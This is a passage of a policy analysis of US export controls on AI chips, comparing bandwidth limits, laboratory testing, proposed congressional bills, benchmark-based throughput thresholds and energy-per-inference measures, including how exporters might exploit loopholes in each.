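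The Groq chip passes the bandwidth test with a score of zero, even though its on-chip memory is about 17 times faster than the H200's DRAM. Passing does not guarantee a licence. In *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, the think tank IAPS notes that the tariff announcement accompanying the rule covers only the H200 and MI325X, and infers that the government will approve only those two. According to BIS's summary, the rule also applies only to chips that were commercially available in the United States when the rule came out, although the amended regulation does not repeat this condition.

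BIS carefully defined the bandwidth it counts, which partly settles which memory counts. Total DRAM bandwidth covers all traffic between the chip and DRAM chips, whether they share its package, as HBM does, or sit beside it on the circuit board, as GDDR does. It excludes traffic to memory that the chip reaches over an interconnect if the exporter has already included that traffic in the chip's "interconnect bandwidth". Interconnect bandwidth is the total transfer rate, in both directions, over all the chip's inputs and outputs, except for connections to other chips in the same package.

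The exception prevents double counting but may also leave a gap. The rule requires exporters to disclose interconnect bandwidth but doesn't limit it. A designer could keep 6,400 gigabytes per second of local DRAM bandwidth and add 2,000 more through links to memory elsewhere in the server. The chip could then read from DRAM at 8,400 gigabytes per second and stay under the 6,500 limit. Linked memory takes longer to respond, but decode reads the weights in a predictable order, so the delay might not matter much.

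The combined TPP of a product's exports to China and Macau also cannot exceed half the combined TPP of the same product shipped for use in the United States since it went on sale. IAPS estimates this ceiling at about 900,000 H200-equivalents, or roughly 14 billion TPP. A new product with no US shipments would have a ceiling of zero.

### What the laboratory has to confirm

The rule also introduces physical testing, which earlier rules based on TPP did without. Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory has to confirm that four properties of the chips are at or below the values in the licence application:

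- total processing performance
- total DRAM bandwidth
- interconnect bandwidth
- the capacity of the DRAM in the same package as the chip

The applicant must also report the chip's peak power consumption at maximum TPP, but the laboratory does not have to confirm it. The regulation does not require the laboratory to test security, although BIS described the testing in its press release as a check of "performance and security".

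The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, test the chips there, and have no financial interest in any party to the sale beyond its fee. No company from China or another arms-embargoed country may control it. BIS can revoke a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason, which suspends case-by-case review for the exporters who use it until they find another laboratory. The risk of revocation gives the laboratory some reason to be careful, although the exporter still chooses and presumably pays it.

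It is hard to confirm that a chip is no faster than its stated specification. The laboratory can check memory capacity by counting the memory stacks, but any speed it measures is only a minimum. A chip that runs at 700 teraFLOPS in a test could have a true peak of 989, or a higher peak that the manufacturer has locked in software. To rule out a locked peak, the laboratory would have to examine how the manufacturer limited the chip, and BIS does not specify a method.

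TPP is a theoretical figure that no laboratory can measure directly, so part of the test will be checking the exporter's documents and the arithmetic in them.

The laboratory may test a representative sample that it selects from each batch. BIS does not set a sample size. If 5% of the chips in a large batch were faster than declared, a random sample of 50 would miss all of them about 8% of the time. If the share were 1%, it would miss them 61% of the time. Sampling can therefore detect a manufacturer who misstates the specification of a whole product, but it cannot reliably detect a few mislabelled units.

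IAPS also sees the requirement as a way for the government to collect a 25% tariff on chips bound for China. The H200 is made abroad, so testing it in the United States means importing it first, which triggers the tariff. A direct charge on exports might be illegal. If collecting the tariff was the main motive, the requirement is weaker evidence that BIS considers datasheets unreliable. IAPS is also sceptical about the other certifications, such as the one that sales to China will not delay US orders, because BIS has no good way to check them. The four hardware properties are among the easier parts of the application to verify.

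### Bandwidth limits in Congress

Bills in both houses of Congress would go further and use bandwidth to decide which chips need a licence. The U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* would have given American buyers priority over buyers in China and other countries of concern. It covered data-centre chips that reached the TPP and density limits in 3A090, and also any that reached one of three new limits:

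- DRAM bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second
- interconnect bandwidth of 1,100 gigabytes per second
- a sum of the two of 1,700 gigabytes per second

An October 2025 text from the House Select Committee on the CCP contains matching limits on TPP, density and DRAM. The limits follow the wording of the April 2025 licence requirement for the H20 and specify a number for its vague "combination thereof". Transformer reported in *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* that limits like these would have brought the H20 under the act. The Senate passed the act as part of its 2025 defence bill, but the act did not become law.

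The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which Senator Jim Banks and others introduced in April 2026, contains the same three limits, as does a House version summarised in PolicyRisk's *AI OVERWATCH Act*. On 3 December 2026 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress had not yet voted on the combined bill, and its limits may differ from those in the April text.

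The limit on the sum stops a designer from building a chip just below both separate limits. A chip with 1,399 GB/s of DRAM bandwidth could have at most about 300 GB/s of interconnect bandwidth. The limit on the sum also closes the gap in the January rule, because remote memory counts toward the sum whether an exporter classifies it as DRAM or interconnect bandwidth.

At these levels, two HBM3 stacks or a single HBM4 stack would be enough to exceed the DRAM limit. In practice the bills would cover nearly any new data-centre AI chip with HBM, much like the Institute for Progress's proposal to control chips by the type of memory in their package. The results for the six test devices are less even:

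| Device | What would bring it under the bills |
|---|---|
| H100 | TPP, density and DRAM bandwidth |
| H20 | DRAM bandwidth and the sum |
| Groq, first generation | TPP and density |
| Analog or optical multiplier | no clear limit |
| Spiking chip | interconnect bandwidth, if its links are fast enough |
| Taalas | TPP, if multiplication by a hard-wired weight counts |

The technical limits apply only to circuits with "digital processing units", so an exporter of a purely optical chip could make the same argument as under 3A090. Both bills also cover products that are "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" to those in 3A090. Officials could use that clause to control an optical or spiking chip, but an exporter cannot calculate similarity from a datasheet.

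Rules that apply when a chip reaches any one limit also tend to cover products they weren't meant to control. A 64-port network switch with 800 gigabits per second per port carries 6,400 gigabytes per second in each direction, almost six times the interconnect limit. If its chip contains even a small digital processor, the bills might cover it when read literally. They could also cover server CPUs. A CPU with 850 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth and 1,000 gigabytes per second of link bandwidth would be under the separate limit for each but over the limit for their sum. The *AI OVERWATCH Act* excludes CPUs, but the *GAIN AI Act* did not.

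The 2026 bill also has a stricter category of "restricted" circuits, for which it sets no bandwidth limit. A chip is restricted if its TPP is at least 21,000, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 21. Chips first marketed after 1 January 2026 are restricted if they reach the TPP and density limits in 3A090. The H200, with a density of 19.4, would not be restricted.

The bill's density limit may be meant to restrict smaller versions of newer chips. Nvidia's B200, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H200, joins two large dies and has a TPP of about 36,000. A one-die version would have a TPP of about 18,000 and bandwidth of about 4,000 gigabytes per second, below both limits in the January rule. But with about 800 square millimetres of silicon, its density would be 22.5, and the bill would restrict it.

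The bill only partly codifies the technical limits in the H200 rule, although the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) describes it as codifying the rule's export controls. It keeps the 21,000 TPP limit but drops the limit of 6,500 gigabytes per second on DRAM bandwidth. An older chip with 15,000 TPP and 8,000 gigabytes per second of DRAM bandwidth would therefore face a presumption of denial under the rule but fall outside the bill's restricted category.

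### A threshold tied to China's best chip

The limits described so far are all fixed numbers that someone has to update. John Moolenaar (2025), chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, wrote to the Commerce Secretary in August to propose a "rolling technical threshold" that would rise as Chinese chips improved. Under his proposal, American companies could sell China only chips that were at most marginally better than the best chip Chinese companies could produce in commercially relevant numbers.

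BIS would set the threshold using four parameters: TPP, performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth. It would base the values on a yearly intelligence assessment of China's chip industry. Moolenaar argued that a threshold based on American technology, such as a rule allowing sales of the fourth-best US chip to China, would rise with US progress regardless of what China could make itself. Chips only slightly better than Chinese ones would keep Chinese customers dependent on American suppliers without adding much to those customers' capabilities.

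The letter does not specify how large a marginal improvement is, or whether a chip would have to exceed the limit on one parameter or on all four. Whether one or all four are required would determine whether some familiar chips are controlled. Moolenaar names Huawei's Ascend 910C as China's leading chip. Public estimates put it at about 780 teraFLOPS at 16 bits, or 12,480 TPP, with 3,200 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. With a 10% margin, the limits would be about 13,700 TPP and 3,520 gigabytes per second.

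The H100 is above that TPP limit and below the bandwidth limit, while the reverse is true of the H20. BIS would block both chips if exceeding any one of the four limits were enough, and allow both if a chip had to exceed all four. Oddly, the stricter rule would also let a company sell China a chip with more than five times the H20's TPP, but not the H20 itself.

A rolling threshold addresses the problem of fixed limits becoming outdated, but it makes the limits less predictable. Designing a chip takes years, and a company could not know what the limits would be when its product was ready. Exporters could compare their chips with the published limits but could not verify the intelligence used to set them. Huawei might also affect the threshold through what it discloses. If it overstated its chips' performance and the assessment relied on those claims, China would gain access to better American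 chips.

The assessment itself would require far more than four figures. A U.S. House of Representatives (2026) amendment drafted in June would order a study of Chinese AI chips that covers, among other things, their operations per second at each precision, memory capacity, die size, process node, energy efficiency, and manufacturing cost and yield. Officials would need yield and cost data to judge whether China could produce a chip in large quantities, and companies rarely publish either.

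Moolenaar combined the threshold with a cap on total quantity, since many chips below the limits can add up to a large amount of computing power. He said China's total computing power, including from domestically produced chips, should stay below 10% of the US total. The January 2026 rule also limits quantity, but the limit is based on US sales of the same product and doesn't count what China already has.

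### Better fit against more data

Not everyone agrees that AI chip rules need more parameters. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which uses the chip rules as a model for international agreements, concludes that the October 2023 version of 3A090 appears to have covered the relevant chips. It cites as evidence that widespread smuggling replaced legal workarounds. But smuggling shows only that buyers wanted the chips above the thresholds. Nvidia was legally selling the H20 at the same time, and the government had to impose a separate licence requirement to stop those sales.

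Designers could build chips that stay just under the bills' bandwidth limits, but those chips would be far less useful than the H20. A designer who kept the H20's link bandwidth of 900 gigabytes per second would have less than 800 gigabytes per second left for DRAM. On a model with 70 gigabytes of weights, a single user would then get about 11 tokens per second instead of the H20's 57. The designer could cut link bandwidth to 300 gigabytes per second and raise DRAM bandwidth to just under 1,400 gigabytes per second, but the user would still get only 20 tokens per second, less than half the H100's speed.

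The better fit would mean more work for exporters and officials. DRAM bandwidth and capacity would add little of it because manufacturers advertise both. Interconnect bandwidth takes more effort because the exporter has to add up every input and output, including minor ones that a datasheet may list separately or not at all. Neither Senate bill defines interconnect bandwidth or DRAM bandwidth, so BIS would probably have to borrow the definitions from its January rule.

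Of the parameters in current use, area is the hardest to find figures for. Del Sozzo and colleagues mostly left the memory rules out of their analysis because they could not find public figures for the area of packaged HBM. Even TPP figures are not always available, and the Georgetown research centre CSET has asked BIS for guidance on how to calculate a CPU's operations per second.

BIS expects the January rule to add 100 licence applications and 28.3 hours of paperwork a year, or 17 minutes per application. That estimate covers filling in forms but not the cost of bringing chips to a laboratory and testing them.

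An any-limit rule also demands more proof from exporters than from officials. An official can show that a chip needs a licence by establishing that one value is above its limit, and can pick the easiest to check, while an exporter who wants to ship without a licence has to establish that every value is below its limit. This is a minor task for a large company, but a small one may lack the figures for a component it bought from someone else. The official loses this advantage if the seller understates a value, because the official may then have to test every value to find the one above its limit.

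A combination of limits does not restrict any property that it leaves out. If nine-tenths of its multipliers were removed, the SRAM chip that Davies and colleagues modelled would have a TPP of about 900 and no DRAM. It would then fall within every numerical limit in 3A090, the January rule and the bills, as long as its links stayed below 1,100 gigabytes per second, even though its on-chip bandwidth is about 24 times the H200's memory bandwidth.

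## Delivered throughput on a reference workload

An SRAM chip with most of its multipliers removed can pass every limit on TPP, density, DRAM and links and still generate text very quickly. Officials could catch it by looking at its output instead of its parts. They would run a fixed model on the hardware under fixed conditions and require a licence if it produced more than a set amount per second. For a language model,

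delivered throughput = output tokens completed ÷ seconds taken

The tokens count only if the answers are accurate enough and arrive quickly enough.

Gordon Bell asked for benchmarks in 1991, and BIS used one in 2006 to set the weights in Adjusted Peak Performance, but nobody appears to have drafted a throughput threshold for AI chips. The 2026 bills in Congress and the rolling threshold that Moolenaar proposed for the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) both use datasheet values. Moolenaar's letter describes the rolling threshold's four parameters as "observable, auditable".

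### MLPerf as a model rule

The closest thing to a finished rulebook is MLPerf Inference, a set of speed tests that the industry consortium MLCommons runs about twice a year. MLCommons describes the suite as architecture-neutral, representative and reproducible, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025). Each test combines a trained model with a dataset and a quality target. As MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* explains, a standard program called a load generator then sends requests in one of four patterns:

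- In the single-stream test, requests arrive one at a time, and the result is the delay.
- The multi-stream test sends several inputs together and also measures delay.
- In the server test, requests arrive at random moments. The result is the highest rate the system can sustain within set delay limits.
- In the offline test, all the requests are available from the start, and only total throughput matters.

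The Llama 2 70B test, for example, has a standard accuracy floor of 99% of the original model's score. In its server version, 99% of requests must get their first token within 2 seconds and later tokens at an average of no more than 200 milliseconds each. A control could adopt these conditions and add a threshold in tokens per second.

A throughput figure would mean little unless the rule also specified everything else that affects the result. MLPerf specifies some of these factors and leaves the rest to the submitting company.

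| What a rule has to fix | How MLPerf handles it |
|---|---|
| Model | The Closed division requires the reference model. The Open division allows another model or retraining |
| Accuracy floor | A quality target for each model |
| Precision | The submitter's choice, if accuracy stays above the floor |
| Batch size | The submitter's choice, within the delay limits |
| System boundary | The whole system, from one chip to hundreds |
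| Software version | The submitter's choice, with the code disclosed |
| Who runs the test | The submitter, subject to review and audit |

MLPerf can leave this many choices to submitters because they all want high scores. An exporter whose hardware is near a control threshold wants a low score, so BIS would have to specify those choices itself or require the best result across all of them.

MLPerf's checks also rest on the assumption that companies want to look fast. MLCommons' *Submission Guidelines* require at least ten minutes per test pattern, and Closed entries need two or three further runs to show that the system took no forbidden shortcuts. MLCommons supplies a program that checks the files before submission. Jiang's *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* (2022) allow an auditor to investigate anything suspicious, even if it is not on the list of steps. These checks help find results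 that are too good, but an auditor would have no grounds to object if a company tested its chip honestly with mediocre software.

Another problem is that MLPerf rates whole systems, whereas 3A090 classifies chips. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that AMD won both DeepSeek-R1 tests in the September 2026 round with 512 of its MI355X chips, while Nvidia entered systems of 288 chips. BIS could divide each result by the number of chips, but NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* cautions that per-chip performance is not a primary metric of the suite. A weak network between the chips would also lower the per-chip result.

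Results also go out of date. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* allow comparisons only between compatible versions of the same test. BIS would have to either keep an old version and rate new chips on a model nobody uses any more, or reset the threshold whenever the test changed. Rißka, in *MLPerf Inference v6.1*, puts the September 2026 results at about 5.7 times those of a year earlier. Larger systems account for part of that increase, but a fixed threshold would still have gone out of date very quickly.

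### Peak and delivered performance

Even record results use little of a chip's peak arithmetic. In MLPerf Inference v6.0, from April 2026, 288 of Nvidia's GB300 chips generated 2,494,310 tokens per second from DeepSeek-R1 in the offline test, according to NVIDIA. That is about 8,660 tokens per second per chip. DeepSeek-R1 uses about 37 billion of its weights for each token, which takes 74 billion operations:

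8,660 × 74 billion ≈ 640 teraFLOPS

The GB300's dense peak at 4 bits is about 15,000 teraFLOPS, so generating the text used about 4% of it. The true share is somewhat higher, because this calculation leaves out reading the prompts and relating each token to earlier ones. Somala's figure of about 10% for typical token generation is broadly similar.

Software can greatly change a chip's delivered throughput without any change to the hardware. NVIDIA reports that software alone raised the throughput of its 72-chip GB300 rack by up to 2.7 times between September 2025 and April 2026. HardverFokusz.hu reports a further gain of up to 1.6 times by September 2026, and Rißka found that one Intel setup had become up to 36% faster over the same five months. These are the best results among several tests, possibly on different models, so multiplying the gains together would be wrong. But a rating from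 a chip's first months could be little more than a third of what the same chip delivers half a year later.

Poor measurement explains little of this, because companies that run similar software on similar hardware get similar results. Nine AMD partners submitted results for v6.0, and theirs were within 4% of AMD's own, according to NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference*.

Software also makes chips with similar specifications perform differently. Huawei's Ascend 910C has about 79% of the H100's TPP and 96% of its memory bandwidth, so one would expect it to run language models at roughly 79% to 96% of the H100's speed. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference* reports that it reached only 60% in DeepSeek's tests, and that hand-tuned code could raise the figure.

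The claim that Huawei's 910C reaches 60% of the H100's speed has become a standard fact about Chinese hardware, but its sourcing is weak. The Standard's *New Huawei chip challenges Nvidia* gives the figure as "up to 60 percent" and traces it to an article on a WeChat account. Connatser's *Huawei adds DeepSeek-optimized inference support for its Ascend AI GPUs* quotes a post on X that attributes it to developers' experience. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* uses it as evidence about training, although the other reports concern inference. McGuire also restates it as the H100 being 60% better, but if the 910C reaches 60% of the H100's speed, the H100 is 67% faster.

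A shortfall of roughly this kind is still plausible. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. But Huawei and the start-up SiliconFlow later reported that a cluster of 910Cs ran DeepSeek-R1 faster than systems with H800s or H100s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's brute force AI tactic seems to be working*. The cluster links 384 chips, and its builders wrote software for that purpose. Any delivered-performance figure for the 910C therefore applies only to a particular system and date.

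This would matter a great deal for Moolenaar's rolling threshold. With a 10% margin over the 910C, a limit based on TPP would let American companies sell chips to China with up to 87% of the H100's rating. A limit based on the 60% figure would allow up to 66%, and it would rise whenever Huawei's programmers improved their code.

### How the workload decides the ranking

Testing chips on a different workload can reverse the result. *SPAD* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2025) proposes two chips for data centres that run prefill and decode on separate machines. The Prefill Chip has about twice the H100's arithmetic capacity and cheaper, slower memory. The Decode Chip keeps the H100's memory but has about half its arithmetic capacity. Neither chip exists, so all the results come from simulations, mainly of the chips running BLOOM-176B, an open language model.

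| | Prefill Chip | Decode Chip | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 30,720 | 8,640 | 15,832 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 2,048 | 3,352 | 3,352 |
| Prefill speed (H100 = 1) | 1.08 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Decode speed (H100 = 1) | 0.80 | 0.97 | 1 |

If a rule controlled every chip with at least 90% of the H100's speed on prefill, the Prefill Chip would need a licence and the Decode Chip would not. The reverse would be true if the rule measured speed on decode. TPP ranks the three chips correctly for prefill but greatly exaggerates their differences in speed. The Prefill Chip has 94% more TPP than the H100 but is only 8% faster.

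Even "prefill" describes a test too vaguely. Zhang and colleagues find that the Prefill Chip can be slightly slower than the H100 when it processes 256 tokens or fewer at once, or when a prompt has 12,288 tokens or more. The Decode Chip can be slower than the H100 when it handles 256 or more simultaneous requests.

A rule could time whole requests instead of choosing between prefill and decode. In the Microsoft request logs that Zhang and colleagues used, the median code-completion request had a 1,500-token prompt and a 13-token answer, while the median chat request had a 1,020-token prompt and a 129-token answer. The H100 and H20 make a good comparison because each is better at one phase. The table gives each chip's shortest possible times for a single user of a model with 70 gigabytes of 8-bit weights, assuming prefill runs at the chip's peak arithmetic rate and decode at its full memory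 bandwidth. It also includes a 4,000-token reasoning answer.

| Request | H100 (seconds) | H20 (seconds) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion | 0.36 | 0.92 | H100 2.6 times as fast |
| Chat | 2.75 | 2.72 | H20 1% faster |
| Chat prompt, 4,000-token answer | 83.6 | 70.5 | H20 19% faster |

So BIS could make the H20 look like a weak chip or a strong one by choosing the length of the answer.

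The right choice also changes with how people use AI. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) write in *AgentX* that AI agents with long contexts now dominate production inference, and they have published an open benchmark for such work. An agent sends nearly the same text again at every step, so the system can store its earlier results and reuse them. In this benchmark, over 95% of the results it needs are already stored. If the results for 95% of the code-completion prompt were already stored, the method used for the table would give about 0.26 seconds for the H100 and 0.25 for the H20. The H20 would go from less than half the H100's speed to about 4% faster.

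Throughput also depends on the number of users and the permitted delay. *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 platform on MLPerf Endpoints, a newer MLCommons benchmark. The platform produced 48,928.6 tokens per second with 1,536 simultaneous requests, about 61 times the 804.3 it produced with five. Each user got about 32 tokens per second with 1,536 requests and 161 with five. At the higher load, a tenth of users waited more than 9 seconds for the first token. MLCommons publishes the whole curve, but a licensing officer would need one point on it or a rule for combining several.

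In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, serving 70 code-completion requests per second required 36 machines with eight H100s each when every machine handled both prefill and decode. Stricter delay limits raised the number to 45, and looser ones lowered it to 33. Changing the delay limits alone from the stricter to the looser setting would therefore raise measured throughput per machine by 36%. Under the normal limits, a software scheduler that sent prefill and decode to separate machines needed only 25 machines with the same chips.

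One response is to test several workloads and control any chip that exceeds the threshold on any of them. At least one would have to be a training workload, because an inference test can miss a good training chip. A chip with the H100's arithmetic speed but only 2 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth would score about 60% as high as the H100 on the chat request. According to Zhang and colleagues, that cut in bandwidth would lengthen prefill by only 17%, and training resembles prefill. But each exporter would have to get every added workload running well.

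### Hardware that cannot run the test

The best argument for throughput as a paradigm-neutral metric is that two systems get the same rating if they give equally good answers equally fast. Nobody has to decide what counts as an operation in an analog or spiking chip, or what bit length to assign to an optical signal.

This metric works only if the chip can run the reference model, and of the six test devices, only the H100 and the H20 are certain to be able to.

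| Device | Likely result with a 70-billion-weight reference model |
|---|---|
| H100 | a valid rating for the chosen workload |
| H20 | a valid rating, higher when answers are long |
| Groq, first generation | none for one chip, since the weights fill about 300 |
| Analog or optical multiplier | none if noise pushes accuracy below the floor |
| Spiking chip | none unless someone converts the model |
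| Taalas | very high if the built-in model is the reference model, otherwise none |

An analog chip might reach 98.5% of the reference accuracy when the benchmark requires 99%. Engineers can often recover the missing half point by retraining the model to tolerate noise, but MLPerf's Closed division forbids retraining. The Open division allows it but has no accuracy constraint, so its results are not comparable. A rule could allow retraining and keep the 99% requirement, but the exporter would then have to do a small research project before classifying the product and would have an incentive to do it poorly.

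The same difficulty is worse for spiking chips. Engineers commonly convert an ordinary network by representing each number as a count of pulses over several time steps. More steps make the answer more accurate but take longer, so a careless conversion can make the chip much slower. Language models also contain steps, such as comparing every token with all earlier ones, that are hard to convert into pulses. Even Nvidia's engineers, with the most mature software in the industry, still found up to a 2.7-fold improvement by the next round. A start-up's first port of a language model to an unusual chip could easily fall further short of the chip's potential speed.

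The rule would also have to specify how to treat a device that produces no valid result. If BIS counted a missing result as zero, Taalas could escape control by wiring in any model except the reference one. If BIS treated it as a reason for control, the rule would cover tiny spiking sensors that could never run a language model. More devices could run a smaller reference model, such as an image classifier, but the results would reveal little about how well a large chip serves chatbots.

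### Slow software and removable limits

A chip designer can lower measured throughput just by writing worse software, whereas lowering TPP requires removing or disabling part of the chip.

In November 2026, doubleAI used its code-optimisation system, Maxwell, to speed up DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on Nvidia's B200. *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (doubleAI, 2026) reports three times the peak throughput of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. The optimised B200s also beat every comparable published result for the newer GB300. An exporter who had tested the B200 with vLLM could have reported the result truthfully and still stated only a third of the throughput the chip could reach. Under a limit of 1,000 tokens per second, a chip could pass at 950 and deliver 2,850 after the buyer installed better software.

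It would be very hard to prove that an exporter had done this on purpose, because early software for a new chip is usually slow anyway. The company can publish a faster version after shipping the hardware, or the buyer could write one, as doubleAI did for a chip it does not make.

A manufacturer could also leave the software fast and add a limit to the driver, the program through which the operating system controls the chip. Nvidia tried something similar in 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying up its gaming cards. It launched the RTX 3060 that February with a limiter that recognised Ethereum mining and roughly halved its speed, and later extended the limiter to other cards. The limiter relied on the card's firmware as well as the driver, but it failed on some cards within weeks because of a mistake by Nvidia. By May 2022, outside developers had restored full mining speed on most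 of the affected cards.

Ethereum mining was fairly easy to limit, because the card only had to detect one narrow computation and the people working to remove the limit were hobbyists and small companies who wanted to earn more from each card. AI workloads vary far more, and a buyer with a restricted data centre has much more to gain from removing a limit and perhaps a government's help. On the other hand, Nvidia was protecting a marketing policy and might have tried harder with export penalties at stake. The case shows that a limit in software can last about a year against determined users, which is shorter than the useful life of a data-centre chip.

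A limit could also apply only during the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them, and a chip could similarly detect a published reference model and run it slowly. Officials could make this harder by changing the prompts or the model without notice, but exporters who classify their own products would then be unable to calculate their ratings in advance, as they need to.

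### Best results, retests and modelled bounds

BIS could reduce the incentive for weak software by using the best result that anyone had published for a chip. This would work quite well for Nvidia and AMD, since cloud companies and server makers compete to get good results from their chips. It would not help with an obscure chip that has only one customer. It would also make an exporter's obligations depend on third parties, so a product could start to need a licence the day after a company such as doubleAI posted faster code.

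BIS could put such changes on a regular schedule by requiring a new test every six months. It would then detect most software gains and could apply the new rating to later shipments. The same gains would also improve chips already abroad, which retesting would not bring back. The threshold would probably have to rise too, or ordinary software progress would gradually bring older and weaker chips under control.

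A modelled upper bound is harder to game than either method. An official would calculate how fast the reference workload could run with perfect software, rather than measure how fast it runs on existing software. The times in the H100 and H20 table are a simple example. They are calculated with the roofline model from only the arithmetic rate, the memory bandwidth and the size of the AI model, so bad drivers cannot affect them.

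Epoch AI, a research group, published a similar measure in November 2026. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) rates chips for inference with an index that accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as operations. Nexithon Technologies describes its unit as GB300 equivalents. The choice of measure makes a large difference to totals. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by this index, while 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI built the index for research, not as an export threshold, but it suggests that one number can include memory and links without laboratory testing.

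A bound can be far too high, though. For Cerebras's wafer, the bound from memory bandwidth alone is about 500 times the measured speed. To give a closer estimate, the model has to include the time that chips or cores spend exchanging results, which differs by architecture and is hard to find in a datasheet. For an analog chip, the model would also have to predict accuracy, and there is no standard way to do that.

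With a modelled bound, BIS would combine TPP, bandwidth, capacity and link speed in a formula weighted by the reference workload, instead of measuring delivered throughput. This formula may be the most useful part of the proposal. The 2026 bills limit each parameter separately, apart from one sum of two bandwidths, while a workload formula sets how much extra bandwidth makes up for a given loss of arithmetic performance. On the chat request, it gives the H100 and the H20 almost the same rating, so a single threshold could cover both.

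### Testing before export

Measuring throughput requires a working chip with memory, a server, cooling and a complete set of software. A design team can calculate TPP years before the chip exists and change the design if the figure is too high. With a throughput threshold, the team would learn the chip's classification only after paying for its development, and the classification might change with the next software release.

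Foundries would be in a worse position. TSMC may have to decide whether it can ship a wafer of dies that nobody has yet packaged or connected to memory. These dies can't run a language model, so BIS would have to keep TPP or the transistor count for this stage, whatever measure it chose for finished products.

The test is manageable for a finished, well-supported chip. AMD publishes instructions for rerunning its v6.0 results, and in the accompanying log the requests finish after 66 to 67 minutes. An independent laboratory could follow such instructions, and the laboratories that must test chips under the January 2026 rule will already have the hardware. The 4% spread among AMD's partners suggests that the laboratory's figure would be close to AMD's. Most of the work comes earlier, when engineers port and tune the model, which can take months for a new kind of chip. A distributor who resells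 a few hundred chips could not do that work.

The laboratory's result would still be only a minimum, because better software could take a chip that generates 900 tokens per second past a limit of 1,000. A throughput threshold therefore breaks the 2006 requirement that a rating be independent of software, however the testing is arranged. This dependence on software would cause less harm in licence review than in classification. An official reviewing an application for a particular chip and customer could ask for measured results on that customer's kind of work and compare them with the modelled bound. If the chip reached 10% of the bound while similar chips reached 40%, the official would have reason to ask why.

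## Energy per inference

A laboratory that times a chip on a reference workload can also put a power meter on the machine and work out how much energy each output costs:

energy per inference = average power (watts) × time (seconds) ÷ outputs completed

Energy per inference is measured in joules per output. One joule is one watt for one second, and an output can be a token, a classified image or whatever else the workload produces.

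Energy per inference is an attractive measure for unfamiliar hardware because a joule is the same in an optical chip as in a GPU. It can also be used to calculate how much work a site can do with a given electricity supply, since throughput equals power divided by energy per inference. A one-megawatt site produces a million tokens per second at 1 joule per token and ten million at 0.1 joules.

### Watts, peak efficiency and PUE

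Power draw alone does not measure output, and a datasheet's rated power is often a poor guide even to power draw. In *RPU*, Adiletta, Wei and Brooks (2026) measured H100s running a 70-billion-weight Llama model with 32 requests at a time. The chips drew 90% of their rated power in prefill but only 34% in decode. In separate tests of single matrix multiplications with batches of 64 or fewer, an H100 drew less than 30% of its rated power, or 210 watts.

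Like TPP, peak operations per watt ignores memory. The H100 peaks at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second and draws 700 watts, which works out to 2.8 trillion operations per joule. At that rate, a 70-billion-weight model, which needs 140 billion operations per token, would use 0.05 joules per token. But at the single-user limit of about 48 tokens per second, a chip drawing 210 watts uses 4.4 joules per token, nearly 90 times as much.

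Much of the difference is the energy used to read the weights. Adiletta and colleagues cite 3.44 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit for a recent generation of high-bandwidth memory. At that rate, reading 70 gigabytes takes 1.9 joules. Serving more users spreads that energy over more tokens. With seven users, the same chip could produce up to 295 tokens per second, and if it still drew 210 watts, each token would take 0.7 joules.

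Power usage effectiveness (PUE) measures the energy efficiency of a data centre's building, not its chips. Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* defines it as a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.2, cooling and other overheads use 0.2 joules for every joule the computing equipment uses.

### Why an efficiency limit cannot stand alone

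If BIS based an export control on energy per inference, the control would presumably cover the most efficient chips, for example those that use less than 0.05 joules per inference.

| | Small chip | Large chip |
|---|---|---|
| Power (watts) | 1 | 1,000 |
| Energy per inference (joules) | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Inferences per second | 100 | 10,000 |
| Controlled at 0.05 joules or less | yes | no |

The rule would control a chip that might belong in a doorbell and free one that does 100 times as much work.

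Huawei's 384-chip cluster is a real example of a fast but inefficient system. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, it outperforms Nvidia's 72-chip rack while using four times the power. Its peak 16-bit performance is about 1.7 times as high, so each operation uses about 2.4 times as much energy. An efficiency limit that covered Nvidia's rack could easily miss Huawei's faster cluster. Tom's Hardware adds that China has plenty of energy but few advanced chips. Efficiency determines a buyer's total output only if electricity runs out before chips do, and the reverse seems to be true for China.

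Adding a throughput floor solves only part of the problem. If BIS controlled chips that used at most 0.05 joules per inference and delivered at least 1,000 inferences per second, the small chip would be exempt, but so would the large one, because it uses more than 0.05 joules per inference. Adding a power floor instead would also leave the large chip uncontrolled. Any chip that draws at least 100 watts and uses at most 0.05 joules per inference delivers at least 2,000 inferences per second, so a throughput limit of 2,000 inferences per second would, on its own, cover all of those chips and the large one as well.

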